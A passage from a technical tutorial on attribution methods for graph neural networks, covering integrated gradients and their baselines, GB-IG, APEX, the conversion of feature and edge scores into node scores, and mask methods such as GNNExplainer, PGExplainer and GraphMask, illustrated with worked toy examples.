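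The path can also start at a point where the model's output is undefined. Without the self-loop, the mean model's output at the baseline would be $0/0$. At every later point it would be $2t/3t=2/3$, so the output would stay constant, but the slopes for $a$, $b$ and $c$ would be $7/(9t)$, $1/(9t)$ and $-8/(9t)$, and their integrals are infinite. A computer would still return finite numbers, because it evaluates the slopes at a limited number of points. Using the right-hand end of each of 50 equal steps gives 3.50, 0.50 and −4.00, while 100 steps give 4.03, 0.58 and −4.61. Both sets add up to 0. If the software defines an empty average as 0, the output jumps from 0 to 2/3 at the start of the path, and the gradients don't capture that change.

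Comparing the sum of the scores with the change in output reveals this kind of error. Di Mauro and colleagues used this check on separate validation graphs to choose the number of steps for each network. Completeness doesn't show that the individual scores are right, though, since two very different sets in the table above both add up to 0.5.

*Interpreting nodes and edges with saliency maps in GCN*, a tutorial for the StellarGraph software library, applies integrated gradients to a two-layer GCN on Cora. It uses 50 steps, with baselines of zero features for nodes and no edges for links. For one document, exactly the 202 nodes in its receptive field have non-zero scores, as expected. The tutorial also removes nodes and edges one at a time and reports, by visual comparison, that the effects are consistent with the scores.

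The highest node score is 10.03, although the output is a probability and can't change by more than 1. Large negative scores could cancel it, or the software may add up the 50 gradients without dividing by 50, which would make the scores 50 times too large but leave the ranking unchanged.

### Why edges on long paths score less

In the two-edge chain, the output is $g_{uw}\,g_{wv}$. The derivative with respect to either gate equals the other gate, which is $t$ along the path. Each edge therefore scores $\int_0^1 t\,dt=0.5$, and the scores add up to the output of 1. The plain gradients were 1 each and added up to 2.

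The same correction works for any linear network of $L$ layers that sums its messages and has no self-loops or bias terms, where the plain gradients add up to $L$ times the output. With every gate at $t$, an edge's derivative is $t^{L-1}$ times its value on the full graph, because each route through the edge has $L-1$ other gates:

$$\text{IG}_e=\left.\frac{\partial F}{\partial g_e}\right|_{g=1}\int_0^1 t^{L-1}\,dt=\frac1L\left.\frac{\partial F}{\partial g_e}\right|_{g=1}.$$

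In this kind of network, one gradient at the full graph is enough and there is no need to integrate.

When self-loops are ungated, integrated gradients gives each of the $k$ gates on a route $1/k$ of the route's value. In the two-layer sum model, every route with a non-zero value has only one gate, so the edge scores equal the gradients.

Schlichtkrull and colleagues warn that integrated gradients systematically underestimate information that travels through many edges. At $t=0.5$, a single edge delivers half of its message, while a path of three edges delivers only an eighth. In a linear network, the attributions along the path still add up to its full value, but each edge gets only a third of it, even though removing any one edge would block the whole path.

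In a nonlinear network, a long path as a whole can get less credit than an equally useful single edge. Suppose that a single edge and a separate three-edge path can each deliver a value of 1, and that the output is the smaller of 1 and their total, so either alone is enough. At point $t$ on the integration path, the total is $t+t^3$, which reaches 1 at $t\approx0.68$, and the output is flat afterwards. The single edge gets 0.68 and the three-edge path gets 0.32, or about 0.11 per edge.

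Schlichtkrull and colleagues found a possible case of this in a three-layer network that answers questions from several documents. They gave each layer its own gates and compared each layer's share of the total score with the network's accuracy after dropping all of that layer's edges. The full network's accuracy was 59.0%.

| Layer | Share of integrated-gradients score | Accuracy without the layer's edges |
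|---|---|---|
| Bottom | 11.3% | 33.1% |
| Middle | 33.0% | 41.6% |
| Top | 55.7% | 52.0% |

The bottom layer got the smallest share of the attribution, yet dropping it reduced accuracy the most. Schlichtkrull and colleagues explain this by the half-open gates that information from the bottom layer must pass through to reach the top. That can't be the full explanation, because in a linear network every gate on a route gets an equal share, whatever its layer. Nonlinear effects could favour the top layer if the shortest routes to the answer mostly use its edges. The drop in accuracy also depends on how sensitive the network is to losing a layer, which attribution to individual edges doesn't measure.

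### All edges present

A baseline without edges gives no score to an edge that is missing from the graph, because its gate is 0 at both ends of the path. *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data* therefore starts from an adjacency matrix of zeros to score edges that an attacker could remove, and from a matrix of ones to score edges that an attacker could add. The matrix of ones connects every pair of nodes, and the path gradually removes the edges that are missing from the graph.

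The absent node $d$ from the last section has the feature 5. In the mean model with the gate before averaging, if $d$'s edge is the only one missing at $v$, its integrated gradients score has magnitude 0.9, which is exactly the size of the effect of adding the edge. Its plain gradient was 1.125. Under the paper's sign convention, the score is positive when adding the edge would raise the output.

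When more than one edge is missing, an edge's score no longer matches the effect of adding that edge alone. If there were a second absent node with the feature 5, adding both edges would raise the output from 0.5 to 2, and each edge would score 0.75. Adding either edge alone would still raise the output by 0.9.

In a large graph, the all-edges baseline is also very different from anything in the training data. A document in Cora has about four neighbours on average, but in the baseline it would have 2,707. *Are Gradients on Graph Structure Reliable in Gray-box Attacks?* points out that the method takes too much computation for large graphs, because it has to score every entry of the adjacency matrix and compute several gradients for each score. *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data* uses even more computation for nodes whose classification is nearly tied, increasing the number of steps until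 the results are stable.

### Half an edge is not a graph

All of these paths pass through inputs that don't represent any graph in the data, such as a molecule with 30% of a bond. The gradients at these inputs count as much as those near the real graph.

In the mean model with the gate before averaging, the first third of the path supplies 52% of $a$'s score, although every edge there has a weight below 1/3. The sum model is less sensitive, because an edge with weight 1/2 delivers half a message and the slope is the same everywhere. Matuszek and colleagues found that an atom could receive credit in their hand-built networks even though the output ignores it, and they traced this credit to gradients at intermediate inputs.

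Simpson, Millar and colleagues (2025), in *Graph-based Integrated Gradients for Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, object that a straight line isn't defined in a discrete graph. Their method, GB-IG, replaces the line with shortest paths between nodes. To explain the prediction for a node $x$, it takes these steps:

1. Choose a base node $b$ as far from $x$ as possible, counting edges.
2. Find all the shortest paths from $b$ to $x$.
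3. At each step of a path, multiply the change in each feature from one node to the next by the gradient of the output with respect to that feature.
4. Add up the products, divide by the length of the path, and add the results for all the paths.

For feature $j$, the score is

$$\text{GB-IG}_j(b,x)=\sum_{\gamma}\frac{1}{|\gamma|}\sum_i\big[X(\gamma_{i+1})-X(\gamma_i)\big]_j\,\frac{\partial F(X(\gamma_i),A)}{\partial x_j},$$

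where $\gamma_i$ is the $i$-th node on the path $\gamma$, and $X(\gamma_i)$ is its feature vector.

Several nodes may be equally far from $x$. To choose among them, GB-IG gives each shortest path a weight $p$, the product of $1/\deg$ over its nodes, and selects the base node with the highest $-\sum p\log_2 p$ over its paths. This favours base nodes with many shortest paths to $x$. In the four-node example, $a$, $b$ and $c$ tie because they are all one step from $v$ and have the same degree.

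The method uses only feature vectors that real nodes have, so it never needs a fractional atom. It also keeps the adjacency matrix fixed, which avoids fractional edges but means that it doesn't score edges. Its scores reflect how $v$ differs from the base node, not what the base node sent to $v$. If $a$ is the base node in the sum model, the feature changes from 3 to 0 on the way to $v$ and the gradient is 1, so the score is −3, even though $a$ contributed +3 to the output.

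GB-IG also does not satisfy ordinary completeness. Simpson and colleagues replace it with a path-wise version, in which the scores add up to the total change in output from start to end across all paths. Their proof treats each path as continuous and leaves out the division by path length. The algorithm jumps from node to node and divides by path length, so its scores are not guaranteed to satisfy path-wise completeness.

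The experiments compared GB-IG on a three-layer GCN with ordinary integrated gradients using several baselines, including zero features and the input plus Gaussian noise. Fidelity here is the average fall in the predicted probability when the features of the highlighted nodes are set to zero.

| Dataset | Fidelity, zero baseline | Fidelity, Gaussian baseline | Fidelity, GB-IG | Nodes highlighted, Gaussian baseline | Nodes highlighted, GB-IG |
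|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed | −0.052 | 0.003 | 0.018 | 7% | 22% |
| Cora | −0.056 | 0.008 | 0.007 | 9% | 18% |
| CiteSeer | −0.066 | 0.004 | 0.013 | 13% | 22% |

GB-IG did best on two of the three citation networks, but all the effects were small. It also highlighted more nodes, which by itself tends to increase the effect of removing them. On four synthetic datasets with known answers, GB-IG's overlap with the correct nodes was between 0.10 and 0.23 out of 1, compared with at most 0.06 for the other versions.

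The negative results for the zero baseline are surprising because setting a node's features to zero moves the input towards that baseline. In a linear network, removing a node with a positive score this way would always lower the output. The results may arise because the networks are strongly nonlinear between the input and the baseline. The node selection procedure may also contribute, since it rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1 and keeps only nodes that score above 0.8.

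### Exact integrals with APEX

For most networks, software can only approximate the integral. *A Polynomial Architecture–Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann–Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) removes the approximation error by changing the network. Its system, APEX, combines a network called PolyGIN with a rule for choosing where to evaluate the gradient. Aumann–Shapley attribution is an older name, from game theory, for what integrated gradients compute along a straight line.

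PolyGIN is a GIN whose output is a polynomial in the node features. It replaces the ReLU with

$$\sigma(z)=z+\theta z^2,$$

where training sets $\theta$, and it replaces ordinary normalisation with multiplication by trained constants. Summing messages and multiplying by weights don't raise the degree of a polynomial, while squaring doubles it. After $L$ blocks, the degree is at most $2^L$. The derivative along a straight path then has a degree of at most $2^L-1$.

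Gauss–Legendre quadrature, a standard method of numerical integration, evaluates a function at $m$ chosen points and takes a weighted sum of the results. It is exact for every polynomial up to degree $2m-1$, so $m=2^{L-1}$ points are enough, which is eight for a network with four blocks.

For one block, it is enough to evaluate the gradient at the midpoint of the path. Suppose the sum model outputs $z+z^2$, where $z$ is its total, so that the output at $v$ is $2+4=6$. On the path from zero features, $z=2t$ and the derivative with respect to each feature is $1+4t$, which is 3 at $t=0.5$. Multiplying this by the features gives 9 for $a$, 3 for $b$ and −6 for $c$, which add up to exactly 6. An approximation using the right-hand ends of 50 equal steps would give a total of 6.08.

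Feng and colleagues confirmed that eight points reduced the completeness error of their four-block network to the level of rounding error. PolyGIN was about as accurate as an ordinary GIN, but it trained for more epochs (passes through the training data) on three of the five datasets.

| Dataset | GIN accuracy | PolyGIN accuracy | GIN epochs | PolyGIN epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 97.29% | 96.43% | 4,000 | 9,000 |
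| BBBP | 89.90% | 89.85% | 500 | 1,000 |
| BACE | 83.62% | 84.34% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Graph-SST2 | 90.95% | 90.23% | 20 | 20 |
| Mutagenicity | 81.78% | 80.98% | 100 | 800 |

The guarantee excludes models with ReLUs, batch normalisation or attention, and it covers the raw class score but not the probability after a softmax. Users therefore can't apply it to a typical already-trained network. The number of points doubles with each block, so ten blocks would need 512. Repeated squaring can make the values inside a deep network very large, and Feng and colleagues recommend only a moderate number of blocks.

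APEX had better fidelity than the other methods in the paper's tests, including integrated gradients with 50 points. The paper attributes this to the combination of network and attribution rule, and the comparison doesn't show how much the exact integral contributed on its own.

The paper scores features and nodes, but the same argument would work for edges. If all the edge gates in a PolyGIN rise together from 0 to 1, each block adds one to the degree in $t$, and the squaring then doubles it. Four blocks give a degree of 30, so 15 points would make the edge scores exact.

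Even an exact integral depends on the baseline and the path, and these choices can affect the score far more than numerical error does. In the mean model with the gate before averaging, 50 evenly spaced midpoints give $a$'s edge score to within about 0.0002. Placing the gate after averaging instead changes that score by 0.5.

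## Can features, nodes and edges be scored on one scale?

Integrated gradients can score every feature of every atom in a molecule, or each of the directed edges that represent a bond. A chemist usually wants one number per atom or per bond, and some test datasets mark the correct answer only on the nodes. Researchers therefore convert one kind of score into another, often with little comment, and the conversion can change which parts rank highest.

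### From features to nodes

Suppose a node has two features, with scores of 2 and −2. Their signed sum is 0, the sum of their absolute values is 4, and their norm (the square root of the sum of squares) is about 2.83. Only the signed sum preserves completeness. Feng and colleagues use it in APEX, partly because its sign shows whether a node counts for or against the predicted class. Matuszek and colleagues add up absolute values instead. Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues mention only an "optional reduction step", but their formula implies a signed sum.

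The better choice depends on why the two scores have opposite signs. If an atom's charge raises the network's output by 2 and its membership in a ring lowers it by 2, adding the scores gives 0, which hides both effects.

But the same two scores can come from integrated gradients with a null graph as the baseline, where a carbon atom is first labeled "unspecified". If the network gives the "unspecified" and "carbon" entries a weight of 2 each, they score −2 and 2, and changing the category doesn't affect the output. The signed sum of 0 is therefore correct, and the sum of absolute values, 4, would be misleading.

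This choice can also be built into software. In PyTorch Geometric, a library for building GNNs, the function in *explanation.py* that extracts the important subgraph keeps a node only if its signed sum is above 0. It drops the node with scores of 2 and −2, along with every node that lowers the output on balance. Another function returns the nodes whose sum is exactly 0, so a node with a total of −3 appears in neither subgraph. These rules work for masks, which are never negative, but not for signed scores.

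### From edges to nodes

Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues give half of each edge's score to each of its endpoints. Matuszek and colleagues give the whole score to both endpoints when a method scores only edges. A third option is to give the whole score to the node that sent the message. In the sum model, where the edges score 3, 1 and −2, the results are:

| Node | Half to each endpoint | Whole score to both endpoints | Whole score to the sender |
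|---|---|---|---|
| $v$ | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| $a$ | 1.5 | 3 | 3 |
| $b$ | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| $c$ | −1 | −2 | −2 |
| Sum | 2 | 4 | 2 |

Splitting each edge's score between its endpoints keeps the total at 2, while giving the whole score to both endpoints doubles it. The two rules rank the nodes identically unless the nodes also have their own scores to add. Both rules give $v$ a positive score, although its feature is 0. Giving each edge's score to the sender avoids this and reproduces the gradient-times-input scores of the features, at least in this one-layer model.

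Matuszek and colleagues justify their rule by pointing out that if an edge belongs to a chemical pattern, so do both of its endpoints. But the rule favours well-connected nodes. A node with ten edges that score 0.2 each gets 2, while a node whose only edge scores 1 gets 1. The well-connected node ranks higher even though each of its edges matters much less. That ranking may suit someone who wants to know the effect of deleting a whole node, but it doesn't help to find the decisive bond. *A Graph Based Neural Network Approach to Immune Profiling* (2022) also builds node scores from edges, aggregating the integrated-gradients scores of all the edges at each piece of a tissue sample.

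Attention weights show the effect of degree more clearly. Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues turn them into node scores by adding half of each weight to each attached node. If every raw attention score in the four-node example is equal, each message into $v$ has a weight of 0.25, and each message from $v$ to a neighbour has a weight of 0.5, because a neighbour attends only to itself and $v$. Leaving out self-loops, $v$ scores 1.125 and each neighbour scores 0.375, a threefold difference that arises only because $v$ has three edges and each neighbour has one.

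Feng and colleagues convert edge scores differently when they compare methods, marking the endpoints of the highest-scoring edges as important nodes. The number of marked nodes therefore depends on how those edges are arranged. Three edges that form a triangle give three nodes, while three edges with no shared endpoints give six.

### From arcs to edges

Di Mauro and colleagues score an undirected edge by adding the scores of its two arcs, which keeps the total unchanged. A test's result can depend on whether it ranks arcs or whole edges.

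Adding arc scores works for integrated gradients but can fail for occlusion. In the two-layer sum model, suppose $v$ has the feature 1 instead of 0, so the output is 8. Removing the arc from $a$ to $v$ lowers the output by 7, and removing the arc from $v$ to $a$ lowers it by 1. These scores add up to 8, but removing both arcs lowers the output by only 7. Occlusion counts the value that travels from $v$ to $a$ and back twice, because that value needs both arcs. Integrated gradients, with an edgeless graph as the baseline, gives the arcs 6.5 and 0.5, which add up to the correct 7.

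If the original scores are complete, the common conversions affect their total as follows:

| Conversion | Effect on the total |
|---|---|
| Signed sum of a node's feature scores | Unchanged |
| Sum of absolute values | Larger if any score is negative |
| Norm | No fixed relation to the original |
| Half of an edge's score to each endpoint | Unchanged |
| Whole edge score to both endpoints | Doubled |
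| Sum of an edge's two arc scores | Unchanged |
| Average over $N$ nodes | Divided by $N$ |
| Division by the highest score | Depends on the highest score |

*Explainable Multilayer Graph Neural Network for Cancer Gene Prediction* (2023) divides each gene's edge scores by their maximum. The top edge of every gene then scores 1, so the scores can't be compared between genes.

### Counting structure and features twice

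Feature scores and edge scores can't simply be added, even when each set is complete. In the sum model, the message from $a$ is the product of an edge gate and a feature, $g_a x_a=1\cdot3$. Integrated gradients assigns 3 to either one when the other is held fixed. Each score is correct on its own, but adding them credits $a$ with 6, when its message adds only 3 to the output.

If the gate and the feature rise together from 0, they share the credit:

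$$\text{feature}_a=3\int_0^1 t\,dt=1.5,\qquad \text{edge}_a=\int_0^1 3t\,dt=1.5.$$

The feature's slope is $t$ because the gate is partly open, and the edge's slope is $3t$ because the feature has reached only part of its value. Over the whole sum model, the feature scores then add up to 1 and the edge scores to 1, and together they equal the output of 2.

The equal split comes from the path. If the feature rose first, it would score nothing because the edge's gate would still be closed, and the edge would get all 3. The reverse order would give all 3 to the feature. The message depends on both, so the network itself doesn't determine which mattered more.

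*Explainable Multilayer Graph Neural Network for Cancer Gene Prediction* scores features with the edges fixed and then edges with the features fixed. This is a sound way to rank features against each other and edges against each other, as long as nobody adds the two sets of scores together.

In contrast, PyTorch Geometric's *captum.py* has a mode that passes the features and edge gates to the attribution method together, and the tutorial in *Explaining Graph Neural Networks* configures integrated gradients to return both kinds of score. With baselines of zero, integrated gradients would give $a$ a score of 3 if the user asks for feature scores alone, but 1.5 if the user also asks for edge scores. Gradient times input gives 3 to the feature and 3 to the edge in either case, because it uses only the slopes at the real input.

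Joint scores also depend on how many gated edges a value crosses. In the two-edge chain, the output is the product of two gates and one feature, so each gets a third of it. With $L$ gated edges on a route, the feature gets $1/(L+1)$ of the route's value and the edges get the rest. A feature that reaches the output through an ungated self-loop gets the full value. If $v$ also had the feature 3, it would score 3 and $a$ would score 1.5, although both would add 3 to the output. Joint integrated gradients therefore puts features and edges on one scale in that their scores add up, but the feature scores of distant and nearby nodes still aren't comparable.

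### An edge's existence and its features

A bond can matter because it connects two atoms or because it is a double bond. To separate these effects, suppose each message in the sum model is the sender's feature plus a number for the bond type. If this number is 0.5 for the bond between $a$ and $v$, the message is 3.5. Setting the bond's number to zero lowers the output by 0.5, while blocking the message lowers it by 3.5.

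*Heterogeneous Graph Neural Networks with Post-hoc Explanations* (2024), which predicts land use, uses a baseline that sets all node and edge features to zero but keeps the structure of the graph. This measures a smaller effect than that of the whole message, which Schlichtkrull and colleagues measure by applying integrated gradients to a gate that multiplies the message.

In the hand-built networks of Matuszek and colleagues, setting a bond's features to zero blocks the message, just as removing the bond would.

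Ying and colleagues allow GNNExplainer to use a separate mask for each type of edge, but PyTorch Geometric's *gnn_explainer* has only one mask value per edge and no mask for edge features. A high value on a chemical bond therefore suggests that the network uses the message passed along it, but doesn't show whether a single bond would have worked as well as a double one.

### One score per feature

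Gradient methods give each feature a separate score at each node. An explanation covering the whole Cora graph therefore has about 3.9 million feature scores. GNNExplainer, as Ying and colleagues describe it, instead uses one feature mask for every node in the explanation, which for Cora has 1,433 values, one for each word.

In the sum model, a shared mask multiplies every node's feature by the same gate $f$, which makes the output $2f$. The slope, 2, is the sum of the node scores 3, 1 and −2, so it doesn't show which neighbour supplied the value. If $c$ had the feature −4, the output would be 0 for any $f$, and the feature would seem not to matter.

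PyTorch Geometric lets the user choose among the shared mask, one gate per node, and one gate per feature of each node. Its older interface used the shared mask by default, while the tutorial uses separate gates. GNNExplainer feature scores in two papers may therefore be different quantities.

Averaging gradient scores over nodes can cause similar cancellation. Anakok and colleagues tested this on simulated networks in which three features raised the number of connections, three lowered it and 50 were noise. Integrated gradients separated the real features from the noise perfectly, but its average had the wrong sign for every feature that lowered the number of connections. Averaging the gradients without multiplying by the input gave the right sign every time, though it was worse at separating real features from noise.

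A likely reason is that the features were centred on zero. With a weight of −1, a node whose feature is 1 scores −1 and a node whose feature is −1 scores 1. These scores average to 0, whereas the gradient is −1 at both nodes. The sign of the average score then depends on whatever nonlinear effects remain. When a feature had opposite effects in two groups of nodes, no method recovered the signs reliably, even with a separate average for each group.

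### Feature profiles for a whole class

Sahoo and Mishra (2026), in *GRAFT*, combine many explanations to find the features a network uses for each class. Their method starts with the node closest to the centre of the class in the network's last hidden layer. It then repeatedly adds the node furthest from those already chosen, until it has ten varied examples. It runs integrated gradients on each example from a baseline of zero features, and averages the absolute scores:

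$$\mu_c=\frac1{10}\sum_{e}|\text{IG}_e|.$$

The features with the highest averages form the profile of class $c$, which a language model can turn into a written rule. As written, the method scores only the example node's own features, so it misses words that matter only in neighbouring documents.

Sahoo and Mishra state that the profile adds up to the average difference between the examples' outputs and the baseline output. That is true only if no score is negative. For an example with scores of 2 and −2, the profile adds up to 4, but the difference is 0.

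To test the method, Sahoo and Mishra added an artificial feature to 95% of the nodes of one class and 5% of the others, then retrained the networks. The feature ranked in the top three for its class in all 11 combinations of dataset and network, and first in nine. This shows that the method can reveal a shortcut, but not that it does so better than counting, since they acknowledge that a list of the most frequent features in the class would also have found it.

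In every combination, the artificial feature also appeared in the profile of at least one other class. The paper attributes this to the network using the feature for classes other than the target. Taking absolute values may also contribute, because the profile then can't distinguish a feature that counts against a class from one that supports it.

The way a feature's scores are combined across documents also matters. When Sahoo and Mishra kept only the top 20 features on Cora, the network's performance was 0.793 with the mean, 0.741 with the maximum and 0.338 with the median. Most words are absent from most documents and score 0 there, so the median is often close to 0 even for a useful word.

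Retraining a network with a different random seed often changed the profiles. Overlap was measured as the number of features two top-20 lists share, divided by the number that appear in either. It was 0.90 for a GCN on Cora but 0.11 for a GAT on CiteSeer, where two lists typically shared about four features. The retrained networks may rely on different words, so the change isn't necessarily an error in the attributions. An auditor should therefore compute the profile on the network that will be used, not on one from another training run.

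## What changes when the removal mask is learned?

Occlusion removes one part of a graph at a time, and a gradient measures the effect of a small change to one gate. A mask method instead adjusts the gates on all the edges together until the gated graph produces a desired output, and uses their final values as importance scores. GNNExplainer (Ying et al., 2019) is one of the earliest and most influential mask methods.

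### From mutual information to a soft mask

GNNExplainer looks for a small subgraph $G_S$ that carries as much information as possible about the network's prediction $Y$. It measures this by mutual information, the difference between two entropies:

$$\max_{G_S}\;MI(Y,G_S)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid G=G_S).$$

Entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is. With two classes, it is 0 when one class has a probability of 1 and about 0.69 when both have a probability of 0.5. The first term is constant because the network is already trained, so the goal is to make the prediction from the subgraph alone as certain as possible.

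A graph with 30 edges has about a billion subgraphs, too many to test. Ying and colleagues therefore simplify the problem in four steps:

1. They treat each edge $e$ as present with its own probability $\omega_e$, independently of the others, and minimise the expected entropy over the resulting random graphs.
2. They replace the many random graphs with a single weighted graph in which edge $e$ has the weight $\omega_e$.
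3. They write each weight as $\omega_e=\sigma(M_e)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. This keeps the weight between 0 and 1 while gradient descent changes $M_e$ freely.
4. They replace the entropy with the cross-entropy for the class $y$ that the network predicted.

The second step has no guarantee. Ying and colleagues assume that the entropy is a convex function of the graph and justify the step with Jensen's inequality, which they say makes the new objective an upper bound. But for a convex function, the inequality gives a lower bound. They also acknowledge that neural networks aren't convex, and rely on their finding that the search often leads to good explanations.

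The fourth step matters because a network can assign high probability to the wrong class. Suppose it gives a molecule a 0.6 probability of being toxic, which has an entropy of 0.67. A subgraph with a 0.01 probability of being toxic has an entropy of only 0.06, so by entropy alone it would be the better explanation of "toxic". Cross-entropy, $-\log P(y)$, rises from 0.51 for the molecule to 4.6 for the subgraph, so the subgraph is rejected.

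Most implementations add two penalties, and the full loss is

$$L(\omega)=-\log P(y\mid A\odot\omega)+\alpha\sum_e\omega_e+\frac{\beta}{|E|}\sum_e\big[-\omega_e\log\omega_e-(1-\omega_e)\log(1-\omega_e)\big].$$

Here $A\odot\omega$ is the adjacency matrix with each edge multiplied by its weight. The size penalty, with strength $\alpha$, favours small masks. The entropy penalty, with strength $\beta$, is highest for a gate at 0.5 and zero at 0 and 1, so it pushes gates towards 0 or 1. The first term keeps falling as the probability of $y$ rises, and no other term keeps that probability near its original value.

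For each explanation, Ying and colleagues ran 100 to 300 steps of gradient descent on a local graph of fewer than 100 nodes. They then removed low-weight edges and kept the connected piece containing the node being explained. On synthetic data, they made each explanation the same size as the correct one, but a user wouldn't know that size.

GNNExplainer can learn a mask for the features at the same time. Multiplying a feature by a gate would miss important features whose value is close to zero, such as the 0 at $v$ in the running example. The method therefore replaces a masked feature with a value drawn from the other nodes:

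$$X=Z+(X_S-Z)\odot F.$$

Where the mask $F$ is 1, the real features $X_S$ remain, and where it is 0, random values $Z$ replace them. *Explain Graph Neural Networks to Understand Weighted Graph Features in Node Classification* (Li and Saúde, 2020) warns that a mask learned from a single draw of $Z$ depends on that draw. Repeating the draw is slow because each draw needs its own optimisation.

### A mask and a score answer different questions

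To apply GNNExplainer to the sum model, let the output $z=3g_a+g_b-2g_c$ be the score of a class with probability $\sigma(z)$. If all three gates start at 0.5, the slopes of the first loss term are −0.81 for $a$, −0.27 for $b$ and 0.54 for $c$. Gradient descent therefore opens the gates of $a$ and $b$ and closes the gate of $c$. The output rises to 4, compared with 2 on the full graph, and the probability rises to 0.98, compared with 0.88 on the full graph.

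When the mean model applies gates before averaging, the best mask keeps only $a$, which gives an output of $3/2=1.5$. Keeping $b$ as well would lower the output to $4/3\approx1.333$.

| Edge | Gradient, sum model | Best mask, sum model | Gradient, mean model | Best mask, mean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ to $v$ | 3 | 1 | 0.625 | 1 |
| $b$ to $v$ | 1 | 1 | 0.125 | 0 |
| $c$ to $v$ | −2 | 0 | −0.625 | 0 |

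The gradient for $b$ is positive on the full graph because $b$'s feature, 1, is above the average of 0.5. Closing $c$'s gate raises the average above 1, so $b$ then lowers it. Both numbers for $b$ are correct, because the gradient measures the effect of a small change to the full graph, while the mask shows which edges to keep together for the highest output.

The mask also doesn't show how much each edge contributes. In the sum model, $a$ and $b$ both get a 1, although $a$ adds three times as much. $b$'s gate also depends on the size penalty. It stays open at $\alpha=0.005$, the value that Ying and colleagues use, but closes at $\alpha=0.05$ because keeping $b$ reduces the first loss term by only 0.03. At $\alpha=0.03$, without an entropy penalty, the best value for the gate is 0.48.

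The entropy penalty would force that gate to 0 or 1, but it can also trap the search at the worse mask. In the mean model, $b$'s gate rises at first, while the output is still below 1. Suppose it has reached 0.9 by the time $a$'s gate is fully open and $c$'s is closed. The first loss term now pushes $b$'s gate down with a slope of 0.02, but an entropy penalty with $\beta=1$, the default in PyTorch Geometric, pushes it up with a slope of 0.73, so the gate stays open.

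The masks would be different if the goal were to keep the output unchanged with as few edges as possible. Keeping the sum model's output would require all three edges, including $c$, because no smaller set adds up to 2. Keeping the mean model's output would require only $b$, since $(0+1)/2 = 0.5$. This mask shares no edge with the one that gives the mean model its highest output, which contains only $a$.

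The position of the gate matters for learned masks, as it does for gradients. PyTorch Geometric applies the mask after normalisation, which in the mean model would keep both $a$ and $b$. Li and Saúde argue that when a graph's own edge weights filter the messages, a mask should also affect the normalisation. Di Mauro and colleagues trained masks with the gate in each position on 11 dataset-network combinations. Each mask's ranking caused the larger fall in output under its own kind of removal in only four combinations, compared with nine for integrated gradients.

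### When GNNExplainer follows the sign of the gradient

He and colleagues proved that in a network with one linear layer that sums its messages, such as the sum model, the mutual information is highest when the subgraph contains exactly the edges with a positive gradient. For deeper networks, they consider one gate at a time. The best value for a gate is 1 if the output rises throughout as the gate moves from 0 to 1, and 0 if the output falls throughout.

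This result doesn't cover gates that change together. In the mean model, with the other two gates open, the output keeps rising as $b$'s gate opens, yet the best joint mask drops $b$. He and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and test whether the connection holds in practice.

Their first test used graphs of 2,000 nodes, with ten red, ten blue and the rest grey. A one-layer linear network learned to predict whether a node has more red or blue neighbours. They compared GNNExplainer's masks with a simple rule that gives an edge a 1 if its gradient is above a small threshold and a 0 otherwise. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for two proportional lists of scores, was 0.998. The settings favoured agreement because the entropy penalty was off and the threshold was equal to the size penalty.

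The similarity was 0.847 on the four-layer infection network. This is less impressive than it looks because masks have no negative entries, so even a mask that keeps every edge has a similarity of 0.71 with one that keeps half of them.

The first test also shows how masks lose negative evidence. For a node that the network labels "more red", a blue neighbour counts against the label and a grey neighbour is irrelevant, but GNNExplainer gives both edges a score close to 0. The grey edge's score falls that low only because of the size penalty. Its gradient is otherwise almost zero, which would leave its gate near its random starting value.

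He and colleagues recover the negative evidence by running GNNExplainer a second time with the opposite class as its target, then subtracting the new mask from the original. The result had a similarity of 0.974 to the raw gradients. In the sum model, the second mask would keep only $c$, and the difference would be 1, 1 and −1, which matches the signs of the gradients (3, 1 and −2) but not their sizes.

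The remedy is less clear with more than two classes, because no single class is the opposite of the prediction. In a version of the test with red, blue and green nodes, even the gradients no longer gave the other colours negative scores. A network with a separate output for each class can learn the evidence for "red" without learning evidence against it.

The sign changes described earlier affected almost all edges in graph classification, so the result for single gates rarely applies there. GNNExplainer's masks still resembled those from the positive-gradient rule. He and colleagues suggest that the penalties cause this resemblance by pushing gates to 0 or 1 early, which can discard an edge whose gradient would have turned positive at a lower gate value.

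### One explainer for many graphs

GNNExplainer runs a new search for every prediction. To explain a whole class, Ying and colleagues pick a typical node, align the explanations of other nodes in the class with that node's explanation, and take the median of the aligned adjacency matrices. For molecules that cause mutations, the resulting prototype contained the nitro group, NO₂, which is known to cause them. But matching graphs is difficult when neighbourhoods vary, and they tried the method with sets of only ten explanations.

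Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, train a single explainer on many graphs instead. Their method, PGExplainer, uses a small neural network that takes the trained GNN's vectors for the two nodes of an edge and returns a number $w$ for that edge. During training, it turns $w$ into a random gate:

$$s=\sigma\Big(\frac{\log u-\log(1-u)+w}{\tau}\Big),\qquad u\text{ uniform between 0 and 1}.$$

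The temperature $\tau$ controls how close the gates are to 0 or 1. With $w=1$, lowering $\tau$ from 1 to 0.2 moves the gate from 0.73 to 0.99 when $u=0.5$, and from 0.23 to 0.0025 when $u=0.1$. The gate exceeds 0.5 with probability 0.73 at either temperature, so a low temperature approximates switching the edge on or off at random while keeping the formula differentiable. The training objective is the same as GNNExplainer's, but applied to all the graphs together.

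Explaining a new graph then takes one pass through the small network instead of hundreds of optimisation steps. Luo and colleagues also report that explanations of graph classification are up to 24.7% more accurate, in relative terms, than those of the best earlier method. But the explainer can't distinguish between edges that have the same vector. Later methods that share one explainer in this way include Gem, OrphicX and PAGE (*Parametric Generative Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, 2024).

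### Hard gates in GraphMask

Like PGExplainer, GraphMask (Schlichtkrull et al.) trains one explainer on a whole dataset. But GraphMask has separate gates for each layer, and it closes the gates on unwanted messages completely, replacing those messages with a learned vector.

A sigmoid never returns exactly 0. GraphMask therefore stretches the random gate $s$ to a slightly wider interval, from $l<0$ to $r>1$, and cuts off the ends:

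$$z=\min\big(1,\max(0,\;s\,(r-l)+l)\big).$$

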